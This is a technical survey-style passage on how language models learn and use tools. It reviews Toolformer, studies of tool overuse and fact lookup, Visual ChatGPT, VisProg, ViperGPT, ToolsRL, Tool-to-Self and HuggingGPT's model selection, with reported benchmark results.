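On T-REx, Toolformer with greedy decoding came surprisingly close to calling tools exactly when it needed them. It answered 59.7% of the statements without a call and got 44.3% of those right, compared with 34.9% of all statements when its tools were disabled. It was therefore skipping calls on the statements it was better at. For the overall average to be 34.9%, the model without tools must have answered only about 21% of the remaining statements correctly. With a tool call, it got 53.0% of them right.

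This calibration, meaning that the model calls a tool mainly where it would otherwise fail, disappears under the looser rules. With a top-ten rule, the model makes a call for nearly every statement, and it does badly on the few it completes without one. The extra calls did raise the average score. On WebQS, greedy decoding produced so few calls that the tools hardly affected the score, and switching to the top-three rule added 7 points. Going from three to ten increased the number of calls but added nothing on WebQS and 0.6 points on T-REx.

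Training taught the model something about when to call a tool, but the signal was too weak to use unaltered, and the team raised scores by overriding it. Later work on tool overuse examines the same trade-off in models trained on rewards. Tool overuse means calling a tool when the model could have answered correctly without it or when the tool cannot help.

### Where the limitations come from

Most of Toolformer's limitations follow from how the team built the training data. The model cannot chain tools by using one tool's result as the input to another. For the question about Ronaldo's club, the best approach would be to get today's date from the calendar and then give it to Atlas along with the question, but the team allowed only one call per input. Lifting the limit would not have been enough, because the calls in the training data were written independently, so the model had no examples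 of chains to learn from.

For much the same reason, Toolformer can't refine a search. Its training examples contained a query, a result and then the rest of the web page, but never a second query that improved on the first. WebGPT could refine its searches, but it was trained on human demonstrations.

Whether Toolformer calls a tool can also depend on how a question is worded. Schick and colleagues don't find this surprising, since language models are generally sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Whether Toolformer makes a call depends on the probability of a single token, which anything earlier in the text can change.

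The calculator had so few training examples because they could come only from web pages that happened to contain a suitable calculation. The team suggested repeating the procedure with the improved model, as TALM had done, but did not try it.

Finally, the method doesn't account for how much computation a call takes. The usefulness filter measures only how much a result lowers the loss, so it treats running a large neural network the same as adding two numbers. The rule for starting calls ignores computation too. A fairly simple change would be to require a larger gain from tools that need more computation. But the team had already lowered the thresholds for tools with few examples, so the thresholds would then have to reflect both factors.

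### Stronger baselines

Toolformer's experiments controlled for the effects of fine-tuning, but all the baselines answered from an instruction alone. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, later tested several ways of prompting models to use tools, across different datasets, models and levels of difficulty. Strong baselines without tools were competitive with all of them. The tool strategies also used far more tokens, in some cases by orders of magnitude, without performing significantly better. For questions that required looking something up, writing an answer first and correcting it with a tool worked better than retrieving information before or during writing.

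These experiments prompted the models with a few examples instead of fine-tuning them, so they are stronger evidence against designs like ReAct than against Toolformer. They still suggest that a large gain over a weak baseline is weak evidence of a tool's value.

In 2025, Luo and colleagues tested Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. The version with 70 billion weights got 75.1% right with tools and 45.8% when it reasoned step by step without them, an apparent gain of 29 points. With a plainer prompt and no tools, the same model scored 66.0%, which reduces the gain to 9 points. The researchers suspect that the answer format required by the step-by-step prompt hindered the model.

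They mainly wanted to know whether a model can train itself to use tools without any demonstrations. They described a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and a translation system to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and had it answer training questions from GSM8K and TriviaQA. They then fine-tuned the model on the attempts that ended in the right answer. One version used only correct attempts with a tool call, and another also included correct attempts without one.

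Training on tool calls alone made the model call tools far more often and answer less accurately. On TriviaQA validation questions, the share with a call rose from 14.5% to 67.0%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.9%. On GSM8K, calls rose from 7.2% to 75.2% and accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. The mixed data avoided most of this damage, apparently because the model learned from correct answers without a call that it often doesn't need one. Toolformer's training data offered that lesson less directly, since it included only passages with at least one surviving call.

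The final test compared the model trained on mixed data with the original Llama 3 reasoning step by step without tools:

| Test set | No tools | Prompted to use tools | Trained on mixed data | Questions with a call after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 31.6 | 33.1 | 35.3 | 35.5% |
| TriviaQA | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 7.3% |
| Natural Questions | 41.1 | 38.3 | 40.6 | 7.9% |
| GSM8K | 63.2 | 58.4 | 61.3 | 4.6% |

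PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things in Wikipedia, shows the clearest gain, 3.7 points. Better tool use doesn't account for all of it, because in validation, training on correct answers without any tool calls also raised the score from 31.6% to 33.6%, compared with 35.7% for the mixed data. Results on the other sets range from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.9. Luo and colleagues think that Llama 3 could already answer most of the questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and do most of the arithmetic in GSM8K, without tools. A search engine helps more with questions about things that appear rarely or never in the model's training data.

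Two years earlier, GPT-J could solve hardly any arithmetic problems by itself, so almost any call to a calculator was worthwhile. This is probably the main reason the same basic idea added 26 points in one case and almost nothing in the other.

Counting correct answers may also miss some effects of tools. Megagon's *Does using tools make AI less reliable at reasoning* describes a study, accepted for a 2026 conference, in which tools such as code interpreters raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points. But when the reasoning was compared directly, the models without tools won up to 41.5% more often. The models with tools tended to use a tool's output as a shortcut and gave weaker justifications for their answers.

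### Looking up versus memorizing

Even if better models need tools less often, there is a limit to how far a larger model can do without looking up facts. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A model memorizes a dataset if it returns the right value for every name and attribute.

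The proof works by counting. A model with P weights, each stored in b bits, can take at most 2 to the power bP different forms. If the values are arbitrary, every possible dataset needs a form of its own, so there must be at least as many forms as datasets. Taking logarithms gives

P ≥ (N / b) · Σ log₂ Vₐ

where N is the number of names, Vₐ is the number of values that attribute a can take, and the sum runs over all attributes. The number of weights must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts.

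Houliston and colleagues used invented people in their experiments, each with one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Specifying all four facts about one person takes log₂ 7 + log₂ 16,800 + log₂ 213 + log₂ 100, or about 31 bits. The researchers cite an estimate that language models store around 2 bits per weight in practice. At that rate, each person would need about 16 weights, or 4 per fact. The small models they trained needed about 8 weights per fact to recall 95% of the data.

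They proved that a fixed size is enough for a model that can query a database. Their proof uses a transformer, the standard design for language models, with at most eight layers. It recognizes which attribute the question is about, copies the person's name into a query, and then copies the database's reply into its answer. The number of weights depends on the number of attributes, but not on the number of people in the database. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but does not show whether training will find them.

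With up to about 1,000 facts, the small models with database access memorized the answers anyway, and they did worse than a constant guess when the team connected them to a new database. With more facts, they switched to a general method of writing queries that worked on databases they had never seen, and the model size needed stopped growing. A model seems to learn a general lookup method only when memorizing is harder.

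The team also fine-tuned existing models with up to 8 billion weights either to memorize as many as 50,000 invented facts or to look them up. Memorizing lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, especially for small models, while learning to look facts up left the scores almost unchanged. The models learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps. This fits Toolformer's perplexity results, where adding calls to the text did no measurable harm. Lookups do make each answer slower, since the model must write a query and wait for the reply.

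*T1* (2025) reports a related result about a model that must check whether a sum is correct. Without a tool, the amount of training data the model must memorize grows at least with the cube of the problem's size, but if a tool does the checking, the model doesn't have to memorize any.

Real facts are less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. When Houliston and colleagues gave people with the same family name the same birthplace, address and occupation, the models needed fewer weights because they could store the pattern. The theorem for lookups also assumes that the database returns the correct value for every well-formed query, so it would not hold for a less reliable tool like Toolformer's search engine.

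A database is easy to update, but a model's ability to query it is stored in the weights, where later training can overwrite it. In *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 13 billion weights on one task after another. Models trained to call tools learned each new task better than models trained to answer directly, and the smallest with tools often beat much larger ones without. But the models with tools forgot earlier tasks about as readily as those without, and larger models did not forget less. Mixing examples from earlier tasks into later training reduced the forgetting.

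### Lookups from the start of training

Toolformer added tool use to GPT-J only after the model's original training, when its weights already stored many facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, put the calls into the training text from the beginning. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then filtered out the worst tenth of the annotations. They used the rest to train a smaller model, which annotated a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. The facts went into a database of 54.6 million entries. For example, an annotated sentence about Napoleon's birth has a query for his birth date, followed by the date, just before the words "August 15, 1769".

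The crucial change is that Zhao and colleagues left the values returned by the database out of the loss, whereas Toolformer trained on the annotated text with the ordinary objective. Their model therefore had little reason to memorize those values, but it still had to learn to write the query and use the reply.

They compared models trained this way with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same pages. At 382 million weights, this training raised the score on T-REx from 52.0 to 58.1, and on the rarer facts in PopQA from 22.7 to 50.8. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 60.5 and 29.2. The small model with lookups scored higher than Toolformer on T-REx under the same five-word rule, but the comparison is misleading because both small models trained only on Wikipedia, where T-REx gets its statements. Even the one without lookups almost matched Toolformer.

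Toolformer with its calls disabled did slightly better on T-REx than plain GPT-J, whereas Zhao and colleagues' model fell to 38.5 without its database, well below the 52.0 of its ordinary counterpart. They intended this drop, because a fact stored only in the database can be corrected or deleted there without retraining. Some facts did remain in the weights, since the model still scored 38.5.

The team also tested how selective the annotation should be. They ranked facts by how much a lookup reduced the loss, a measure close to Toolformer's usefulness filter, and trained models with different shares of the facts in the database. The more facts they moved into the database, the better the results, and moving all of them worked best. Toolformer's filter had discarded most calls, but its candidates were guesses by GPT-J, many of them useless, whereas these annotations were mostly sensible before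 any filtering.

The approach covers only facts that can be written as a name, an attribute and a value, and the models are small. It also builds its database from the training text. *KARLA* (2026) is designed for users who already have a database and want a model to answer from it.

The lookup itself can introduce errors. The software compares the query with the database's entries and accepts the closest match if it is similar enough. If no entry is similar enough, the lookup visibly fails, which Zhao and colleagues count as an advantage over models that rely on imperfectly memorized facts. If the closest entry is similar enough but about the wrong person, the model receives a value in the expected format and continues from it. Someone who checks the database later can trace the mistake, but the model has no such check while writing.

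## Visual ChatGPT: a text-only model directing image models

Toolformer learned its tool calls through training, and all five of its tools exchanged text. Visual ChatGPT, published a month later by Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia, keeps the language model's weights fixed and connects the model to tools that read, edit and generate images. The model receives only the names of image files, descriptions of the tools, and whatever text the tools return.

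The Visual ChatGPT experiments used text-davinci-003, an instruction-following model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, rather than ChatGPT. LangChain, an open-source library, runs the tool calls that this model writes and adds the results to its prompt. The language model acts as a controller, dividing a request and passing the parts to other models.

### The image tools

Six of the 22 tools handle general requests. They caption a picture, answer a question about it, generate a picture from text, remove an object, replace an object, or change a picture according to a written instruction. The other 16 form eight pairs. One tool in each pair extracts one kind of information from a picture, such as its edges, a person's pose or the distance of each point from the camera, and saves it as a new image. The other tool generates a full picture from that image and a written description.

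Several tools share a model. The tools for removing and replacing objects both use the image generator Stable Diffusion and a model that locates the object. The tools for depth and surface direction both use MiDaS, a depth estimator. Loading the whole set takes about 42 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to figures in Microsoft's public code for the project, later renamed *TaskMatrix*.

Only the captioning and question-answering tools return text, while the other 20 return the name of a new file. The controller therefore gets all its information about a picture's contents from the user or from these two tools, both versions of a model called BLIP.

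### The Prompt Manager

Wu and colleagues call the software that assembles the controller's input the Prompt Manager. Their formula for one step has six inputs, which in words are:

next output = controller(system rules, tool descriptions, earlier conversation, user's request, steps taken so far, latest tool result)

The language model outputs either another tool call or the final reply. When the conversation exceeds the model's input limit, the software drops the oldest part.

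The system rules explain that the model has tools for working with images, and they require exact file names and a fixed format for calls. They also tell it to break complex requests into steps and to be "loyal" to what the tools return.

Each tool description contains a name, a sentence about when to use the tool, the format of its input and output, and sometimes an example. The tool for style changes, "Instruct Image Using Text", is meant for requests such as making a picture look like a painting, and its input is a file name and an instruction, separated by a comma. Toolformer's training data contained thousands of calls for each tool, while Visual ChatGPT's controller relies on only a few lines of text. The advantage is that a developer can add a tool by writing a new description.

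Because the controller can't see pictures, it relies heavily on their file names. When a user uploads a picture, the software gives it a random name and inserts a short invented exchange into the conversation, in which the user provides a file of that name and the system replies "Received". A picture made by a tool gets a longer name that lets the controller trace the picture's history. This name has four parts: a new code, the operation, the code of the input picture, and the name of the original upload. In the paper's example, `ui3c_edge-of_o0ec_nji9dcgf.png` is an edge image called ui3c, made from o0ec, which goes back to the upload nji9dcgf.

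After each request, the Prompt Manager adds a reminder that the model must use tools to observe images rather than imagine them. The prompt ends with "Thought: Do I need to use a tool?" Because the question is written as the model's own thought, the most likely continuation is an answer.

If the model continues with "Yes", it must write the name of a tool and an input. The software finds both by matching the text against a fixed pattern, runs the tool and appends the result. The model must then answer the same question again. The loop ends when the model answers "No" and writes a reply. ReAct had used this sequence of thought, action and observation five months earlier. If a request is ambiguous, for example because it could refer to more than one picture, under the rules the model should ask the user for details.

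### From a yellow flower to a red cartoon

In the paper's main example, a user uploads a photo of a yellow flower and asks for a red flower based on the photo's predicted depth, then for a cartoon version of it. This takes three tool calls. The codes in the table are invented, but the tools and the naming rule are Visual ChatGPT's.

| Tool | Input from the controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict Depth On Image | `a1b2c3d4.png` | `7f3e_depth_a1b2c3d4_a1b2c3d4.png` |
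| Generate Image Condition On Depth | `7f3e_depth_a1b2c3d4_a1b2c3d4.png`, red flower | `9c0d_depth2image_7f3e_a1b2c3d4.png` |
| Instruct Image Using Text | `9c0d_depth2image_7f3e_a1b2c3d4.png`, make it like a cartoon | `e58b_pix2pix_9c0d_a1b2c3d4.png` |

In the first call, MiDaS estimates how far each part of the scene is from the camera and saves the estimate as an image. The controller receives the new file's name, which shows that a depth estimate of the upload exists but not whether MiDaS separated the flower from the wall behind it.

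The controller then passes the depth file and the words "red flower" to an image generator called ControlNet, which draws a new flower with roughly the same shape and position as the original. The controller again receives only a file name, so its input would be the same if ControlNet had drawn a pink flower or two flowers.

The third call goes to InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures according to instructions. When the question about tools comes up again, the record contains a call for every part of the request, so the controller can answer "No" and give the user the last file. The controller stops because a cartoon step has run, without any evidence that the result looks like a cartoon.

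In the version the paper describes, the controller does not even receive the information that the original flower was yellow. The public version runs the captioning tool on every upload and adds the caption to the invented exchange. Its prompt also includes a warning that a generated picture may differ from what the user wanted, and an instruction to inspect the picture with the captioning or question answering tool. The controller could therefore check the flower's color before replying, but the software does not enforce the instruction.

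### Case studies without success rates

The evidence for Visual ChatGPT consists of a dialogue with 16 rounds and a series of case studies. Wu and colleagues give no success rates. In the case studies, they removed one component of the prompt at a time and showed what happened in an example:

| Removed component | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool's name | The controller guessed names until it hit on a real one or the run ended in an error |
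| Tool's usage | It replaced an object when the user wanted a change of style |
| Input and output format | It passed the wrong parameters to the tool |
| Example of a call | It still chose the right tool |
| Unique file names | It referred to the wrong picture after a new upload |
| Forced question about tools | It answered from the conversation, without looking at the picture |

Removing parts of the system rules also led to failures. A language model can make up the contents of a picture and the names of files if it has no tools, or no rule against doing so.

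Some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. If the controller guesses a tool name, a form of tool hallucination, the failure is obvious because the software has no tool of that name to run. Wrong parameters will often cause an error too. But if the controller picks the replacement tool when the user wanted a change of style, the tool runs normally and returns a valid file name. Only the user can see that the picture is wrong, because the controller works only with text.

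One case per component shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens or how often the complete prompt prevents it. The result without an example in the prompt is especially weak evidence, because one success doesn't establish that examples are generally unnecessary. Wu and colleagues describe examples as optional but still recommend them for more complex uses.

### Loyalty to the tools

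A language model with "yellow flower" in its conversation history can easily write a fluent description of a picture it has never received. The prompt's loyalty rule therefore requires the model to prefer tools to the conversation history and to repeat what the tools return without inventing anything.

This only works if the tools are right. In another of the paper's dialogues, the user asks Visual ChatGPT to replace a sofa with a desk, then to turn the picture into a watercolor, and then what color the wall is. It answers that the wall is blue. If BLIP had returned "green", a controller that followed its instructions would have said green, since it had no other evidence about the wall. The rule reduces how much the controller makes up, but doesn't stop it from repeating a tool's mistakes. Later experiments have measured how readily models accept such mistakes.

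Wu and colleagues argue that combining several image models makes the system more reliable. That is plausible when one tool checks another, but in a chain like the flower example, each tool depends on the one before it. If each of three steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only 73% of the time.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some generated pictures are unsatisfactory because the image models fail or the prompt has unpredictable effects. They propose a self-correction module that would compare the result with the user's intention and edit the picture if the two differ, but they leave it for future work and expect it to make the system considerably slower. The module would also need a reliable way to inspect the picture, and if it used BLIP, it would inherit BLIP's errors.

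The Visual ChatGPT paper lists several other limits. Writing descriptions that distinguish similar tools takes time and expertise in both vision and language. A request that needs several models takes longer than one handled by a single specialist model. The input limit restricts how many tools a prompt can describe, so a library of thousands would need a filter to select candidates first. Connecting outside models through the internet could expose private data.

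The project later added templates, which are fixed sequences of calls for difficult tasks. One template extends a picture to any size by combining captioning, question answering and a tool that fills in missing areas. Templates make the result less dependent on the controller's planning, but a person has to write each sequence in advance.

### Writing the whole program first

Visual ChatGPT chooses one call at a time. VisProg, introduced four months earlier in *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022), has GPT-3 write all the calls at once. GPT-3 is given examples of instructions with matching programs, then writes a program for a new instruction without any information about the picture. An interpreter runs the program line by line, using 20 modules for tasks such as finding objects, recognizing faces and counting.

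VisProg does report success rates. Its test closest to Visual ChatGPT's tasks used 107 image editing instructions, such as hiding one person's face or replacing an object. VisProg carried out 59.8% of them correctly, although the scoring ignored visual flaws in replaced objects. The system displays every intermediate result, so users could see where it had gone wrong and reword their instructions, which raised the figure to 66.4%. These results are for a different system, but they show the risk of judging this kind of design by selected examples.

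On GQA, a dataset of questions about pictures, VisProg scored 50.5%, while the question answering model it used as a module scored 47.8%. Gupta and Kembhavi traced the errors in about 100 cases per task. Faulty programs were the main cause on GQA, affecting 16% of cases. In a task that compared two pictures, a better question answering module could have raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points by fixing errors that a better language model alone would not have fixed.

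*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) used ordinary Python instead of a special program format. It gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a list of functions with short explanations. When asked how many muffins each child in a photo can have if they share fairly, Codex wrote a program that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the first count by the second. The detector found eight muffins and two children, so the answer was four. Python ensures that the division is correct, but the answer still depends on the detector's counts. If the detector had missed one muffin, the program would have rounded 7 / 2 down to 3 and returned it without reporting an error.

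ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, against 44.7% for BLIP-2, the model it used for simple questions. The best model trained on GQA questions scored 72.1%. Surís and colleagues also tested how much each function mattered by replacing its output with an uninformative default and measuring how far the score fell. This is more systematic than removing parts of a prompt in single examples.

Researchers still build on this design. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) has DeepSeek-V3, a newer language model, write VisProg programs, and then trains the vision models those programs call. Training starts with programs that call a vision model once and works up to programs that make four such calls.

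### Models that see for themselves

Later models take images directly as input, so they no longer need a captioner to describe a picture, but they can still use tools to look more closely. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while working on an answer, without calling separate specialist models. OpenAI reported 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. Both models have since been withdrawn from ChatGPT, but the technique has become common.

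The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes tools that turn a picture into text, such as captioners and text readers, from tools that return another view of the picture. The difference affects how far the output can be trusted, because a captioner can report a dog where there is a cat, while a crop contains pixels from the original. The model can still choose the wrong area or misread the right one. OpenAI listed such perception errors and unnecessary tool calls among the limits of its models.

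A model may not use what a tool returns, even when it is the right evidence. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks by intervening in the steps between a call and the answer. Some models called tools, but the returned picture didn't affect their answers. Others used the picture but planned their calls badly. A minority of well-calibrated cases accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. A higher score with tools is therefore weak evidence that a model uses what they return.

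### ToolsRL: learning the tools before the task

One possible reason for poor tool use is that training rewards only the final answer. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way rarely call tools and mostly reason in text. Their method, ToolsRL, first teaches a model to operate its tools and only then rewards correct answers. Both stages use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

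The team started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights that accepts text and images. Its tools enlarge an area, rotate or flip the picture, and draw lines or points on it. These simple operations do exactly what the call specifies, and the team deliberately left out separate models such as object detectors. The model can therefore rely on its tools to work, which was much riskier in Visual ChatGPT.

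In the first stage, the reward depends on whether the model used the tool well. For enlarging, it compares the chosen area with the correct one:

score = 2·TP / (2·TP + 0.1·FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels in both areas, FP the number only in the chosen area, and FN the number only in the correct one. FP has a weight of 0.1 instead of the usual 1 because a crop that is too large is still useful, unlike one that misses the target. Suppose the correct area has 10,000 pixels and the model selects an area ten times as large that contains all of it. The usual formula would give 20,000 / 110,000, or 0.18, while the modified version gives 20,000 / 29,000, or 0.69.

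For rotating and flipping, the model gets a reward of 1 if the picture ends up the right way round and 0 otherwise. For drawing, the reward falls gradually as a line or point moves away from its correct position. With an all-or-nothing reward that required an error below 10 pixels, the model almost never discovered how to use the point-marking tool.

The model must also select the right picture from those it produced. Half of the tool reward comes from its best picture and half from the picture it selects. The model made many redundant calls when only the best picture was rewarded, and explored less when only the selected picture was. A smaller, separate reward covers the output format.

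When the training data for rotation included documents that were already upright, the model again learned a shortcut, often declaring the original correct without trying anything. Removing those documents raised its score on rotated documents from 67.1 to 79.4 and cut the average number of calls from 7.0 to 4.3.

In the second stage, the model can use any of the tools, but its reward depends only on the answer and its format. Each stage lasts 200 training steps. The table compares this approach with training on answers alone and with giving both kinds of reward from the start:

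| Test | Before training | Answers only | Both rewards together | ToolsRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or flipped documents | 50.2 | 62.6 | 58.1 | 77.3 |
| Infographics at low resolution | 50.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 71.0 |
| Small details (VisualProbe) | 28.4 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 46.5 |
| Scientific charts (CharXiv) | 41.2 | 42.0 | 41.6 | 43.5 |
| Tables (TableVQA) | 66.2 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.2 |

The first two rows show how closely the answer matches the correct text, and the others show the percentage of correct answers. Combining both rewards from the start was no better than rewarding answers alone, and it was clearly worse for documents. The same tool rewards helped when they came first, so the order of training matters.

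ToolsRL's advantage is largest for rotated documents, where the right tool almost solves the problem. The team also rotated and flipped the test documents in the same way as the training documents. Learning the tools first brought no benefit on ordinary tables. Mini-o3, a model trained to search large pictures in many steps, scored 55.1 on VisualProbe, compared with 46.5 for ToolsRL.

The model kept using tools after the special rewards ended. During the second stage, it made about three to five calls per question, while a model trained only on answers made around one. Given the results of *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, the number of calls means little by itself, but here scores rose with it on most tests.

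### Tool-to-Self: training a model to do without the tools

Every tool call takes time, and a specialist tool can return an error that the model then repeats. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) uses tools only during training. The model learns to predict what tools would return, and after training it answers without running them.

Cui and colleagues had reason to think this was possible, because an earlier study they cite attributed more than 70% of the gains from training models to crop and enlarge pictures to better vision without tools. They found a similar effect, but it was small and unstable. They looked at questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong alone but right with the help of a tool that only processed information already in the model's input. Ordinary training with tools taught the model to solve up to 19% of these without tools, beyond what training without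 tools achieved, but this fell to 14% by the end of training.

A model cannot learn to recover information it never receives. Software usually shrinks a large photo before a model processes it, and small print may disappear. A tool that works on the original photo can still read it. To find such cases, Cui and colleagues ran each tool on the reduced picture that the model receives. A right answer showed that the information had survived. Otherwise, they increased the resolution where they could and discarded the example where they couldn't. For questions that depended on lost detail, ordinary training with tools had transferred only about 2%, roughly the level of noise.

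The tools were a text reader, a program that converts charts into tables, and an object detector combined with cropping. Training began with about 10,000 examples. A larger model arranged the real tool results into step-by-step solutions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to write the tool calls and predict their results.

The main stage was reinforcement learning, during which the tools gradually disappeared. At first, the software ran every call. Over the first 500 of 600 training steps, it reduced the probability of doing so to zero. When the software withheld a result, the model had to write the expected result itself and continue from it. The real tool still ran in the background, and its output determined part of the reward:

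reward = answer score + 0.5 · similarity between predicted and real results

The team also ran a second copy of the same model that received the real tool results. When this copy reached the right answer, training moved the predictions of the model without tools toward the copy's. The similarity reward trains the model to predict what a tool would return, and the comparison with the copy trains it to reason from that result.

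The next table compares Tool-to-Self with the original model, with a model that had the same start but then trained on answers alone, and with the best result among five models that use tools while answering:

| Test | Original | Answers only | Tool-to-Self | Best with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 87.6 | 87.9 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
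| OCRBench (reading text) | 69.7 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| V* (small details) | 78.5 | 73.3 | 85.2 | 88.2 |
| HR-Bench 8K (large pictures) | 68.5 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 22.7 | 23.7 | 28.9 | 28.9 |

Averaged by category over 11 of the 13 benchmarks, Tool-to-Self scored 74.3, compared with 70.8 for the model trained on answers alone. It was also 3.6 times as fast as answering with tools. On V*, it gained 11.9 points over the model trained on answers alone but 6.7 over the original model, because training on answers alone had lowered the score.

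Using tools still gives better results on OCRBench and V*, where a crop or a text reader can supply detail that the reduced picture lacks. ToolsRL, which starts from the same original model and can enlarge the picture, scored 92.5 on V*, although the two teams' test conditions differed somewhat. The results suggest replacing a tool when it mainly performs a computation and keeping it when it provides new information.

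The gradual withdrawal and the practice in predicting results both contributed. By the end, Tool-to-Self was right and the model trained on answers alone was wrong on 42% of all suitable questions. This share fell to 27% when the team cut off the tools abruptly at step 250, and to 13% when it only penalized tool calls. Leaving out the initial practice in predicting tool results lowered the average score from 74.3 to 71.5.

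Tool-to-Self still leaves the model relying on results that may be wrong, though in a different way. The similarity reward uses the tool's output as the correct answer, so if a text-reading tool misreads a word, the model can earn reward for reproducing the error, even though the reward for the final answer favors the right reading. After training, the model still writes tool requests but predicts the results itself. Late in training, its predictions scored 0.783 for similarity to the real results, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wrong predictions have the same form as correct ones, and without the tools, the model has no outside result to compare them with.

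## HuggingGPT: planning a task, then choosing models from a public library

Visual ChatGPT's controller chooses one call at a time from 22 tools, each with a description written by the developers. The controller in Shen and colleagues' HuggingGPT plans the whole request before any tool runs, and its tools come from Hugging Face, a public library to which anyone can upload a model. The uploader usually adds a description, called a model card, which takes the place of one written by the system's developers. In principle, the system gains a new tool whenever someone uploads a model with a usable card.

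HuggingGPT's controller is an OpenAI language model, such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, with its weights unchanged. The system handles a request in four stages: the controller plans the tasks, the controller selects a model for each task, software runs the models, and the controller writes a response from their results.

### Writing the plan

The planning prompt lists 24 types of task, such as object detection, translation and text-to-speech, and the controller must break the request into tasks of these types. It writes the plan in JSON, a text format that software can read easily. Each task has four fields: its type ("task"), a number that identifies it ("id"), the numbers of the tasks that must finish first ("dep"), and its inputs, or arguments ("args"). The prompt also includes a few example requests with finished plans, and the earlier conversation, so that the controller can find files the user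 mentioned there.

One of the finished plans detects a person's pose in a picture and then generates a picture of a girl reading in that pose:

| Field | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| task | pose-detection | pose-text-to-image |
| id | 0 | 1 |
| dep | −1 (nothing) | 0 |
| args | image: e3.jpg | text: "a girl reading a book"; image: placeholder for the result of task 0 |

The second task needs an image that does not exist yet when the controller writes the plan. The controller therefore writes a placeholder, which is the word "resource" in angle brackets followed by the number of the task that will produce the image. When pose detection finishes, the software replaces the placeholder with the result and starts the second task. Visual ChatGPT's controller, by contrast, had to copy each new file name into the next call. (The request in this example mentions an HED image, a kind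 of edge map, so the plan in the prompt doesn't quite fit it.)

In a longer request, a user asked for a new picture based on someone's pose, followed by a spoken description of the new picture. The controller planned six tasks: pose detection, image generation, object detection, image classification, captioning and text-to-speech. The software runs tasks in parallel if they don't depend on each other.

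### Choosing a model

For each task, the software discards models of the wrong type. It ranks the rest by number of downloads and puts the top few, with their descriptions, into a new prompt. The controller picks one and gives a reason. Limiting the list keeps the prompt short, but the controller never receives descriptions of the models left out.

This choice depends entirely on information from uploaders and other users: the task label, the download count and the description. None of these directly measures how well a model works. Shen and colleagues justify ranking models by downloads in a footnote, saying that downloads reflect popularity and quality "to some extent". They did not compare this ranking with any other.

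Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested whether the most downloaded models are the best. They evaluated more than 2,000 language models from four families, where the models in each family descend from the same original and take the same computation to run. In every family, some rarely downloaded models beat all of the most downloaded 1%. In the Llama 3.1 family, the best rarely downloaded model solved 96.0% of a sample of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the popular version.

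Their results also show that popularity is far better than no guide at all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a mix of benchmarks:

| Family | Random model | Best popular base version | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1 | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1 | 71.3 | 74.7 |

Choosing the popular version instead of a random one adds 11 to 18 points, because most uploads are poor or broken. Finding the best model adds only about 1 to 3 more points in three of the families, but 14 in the Mistral family. The gaps are often larger for a single skill, such as mathematics, which matters because HuggingGPT needs a model for one task. But these are all language models, and the relationship could be different for the image and audio models that HuggingGPT mostly uses.

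Better descriptions would help only if uploaders wrote them. Kahana and colleagues found that over 90% of the overlooked models they identified had no documentation of performance in the area where the model excelled. A controller could not have recognized these models from their cards, even if the shortlist had included them. The researchers propose testing models directly. Their method gives all the candidates the same few questions, cuts the pool to 100 after the first round, and uses the remaining questions on the models still in the pool. With an average of 50 questions per model, it typically found one of the best three or four in a family. To do the same, HuggingGPT would need a set of questions with known answers for each type of task.

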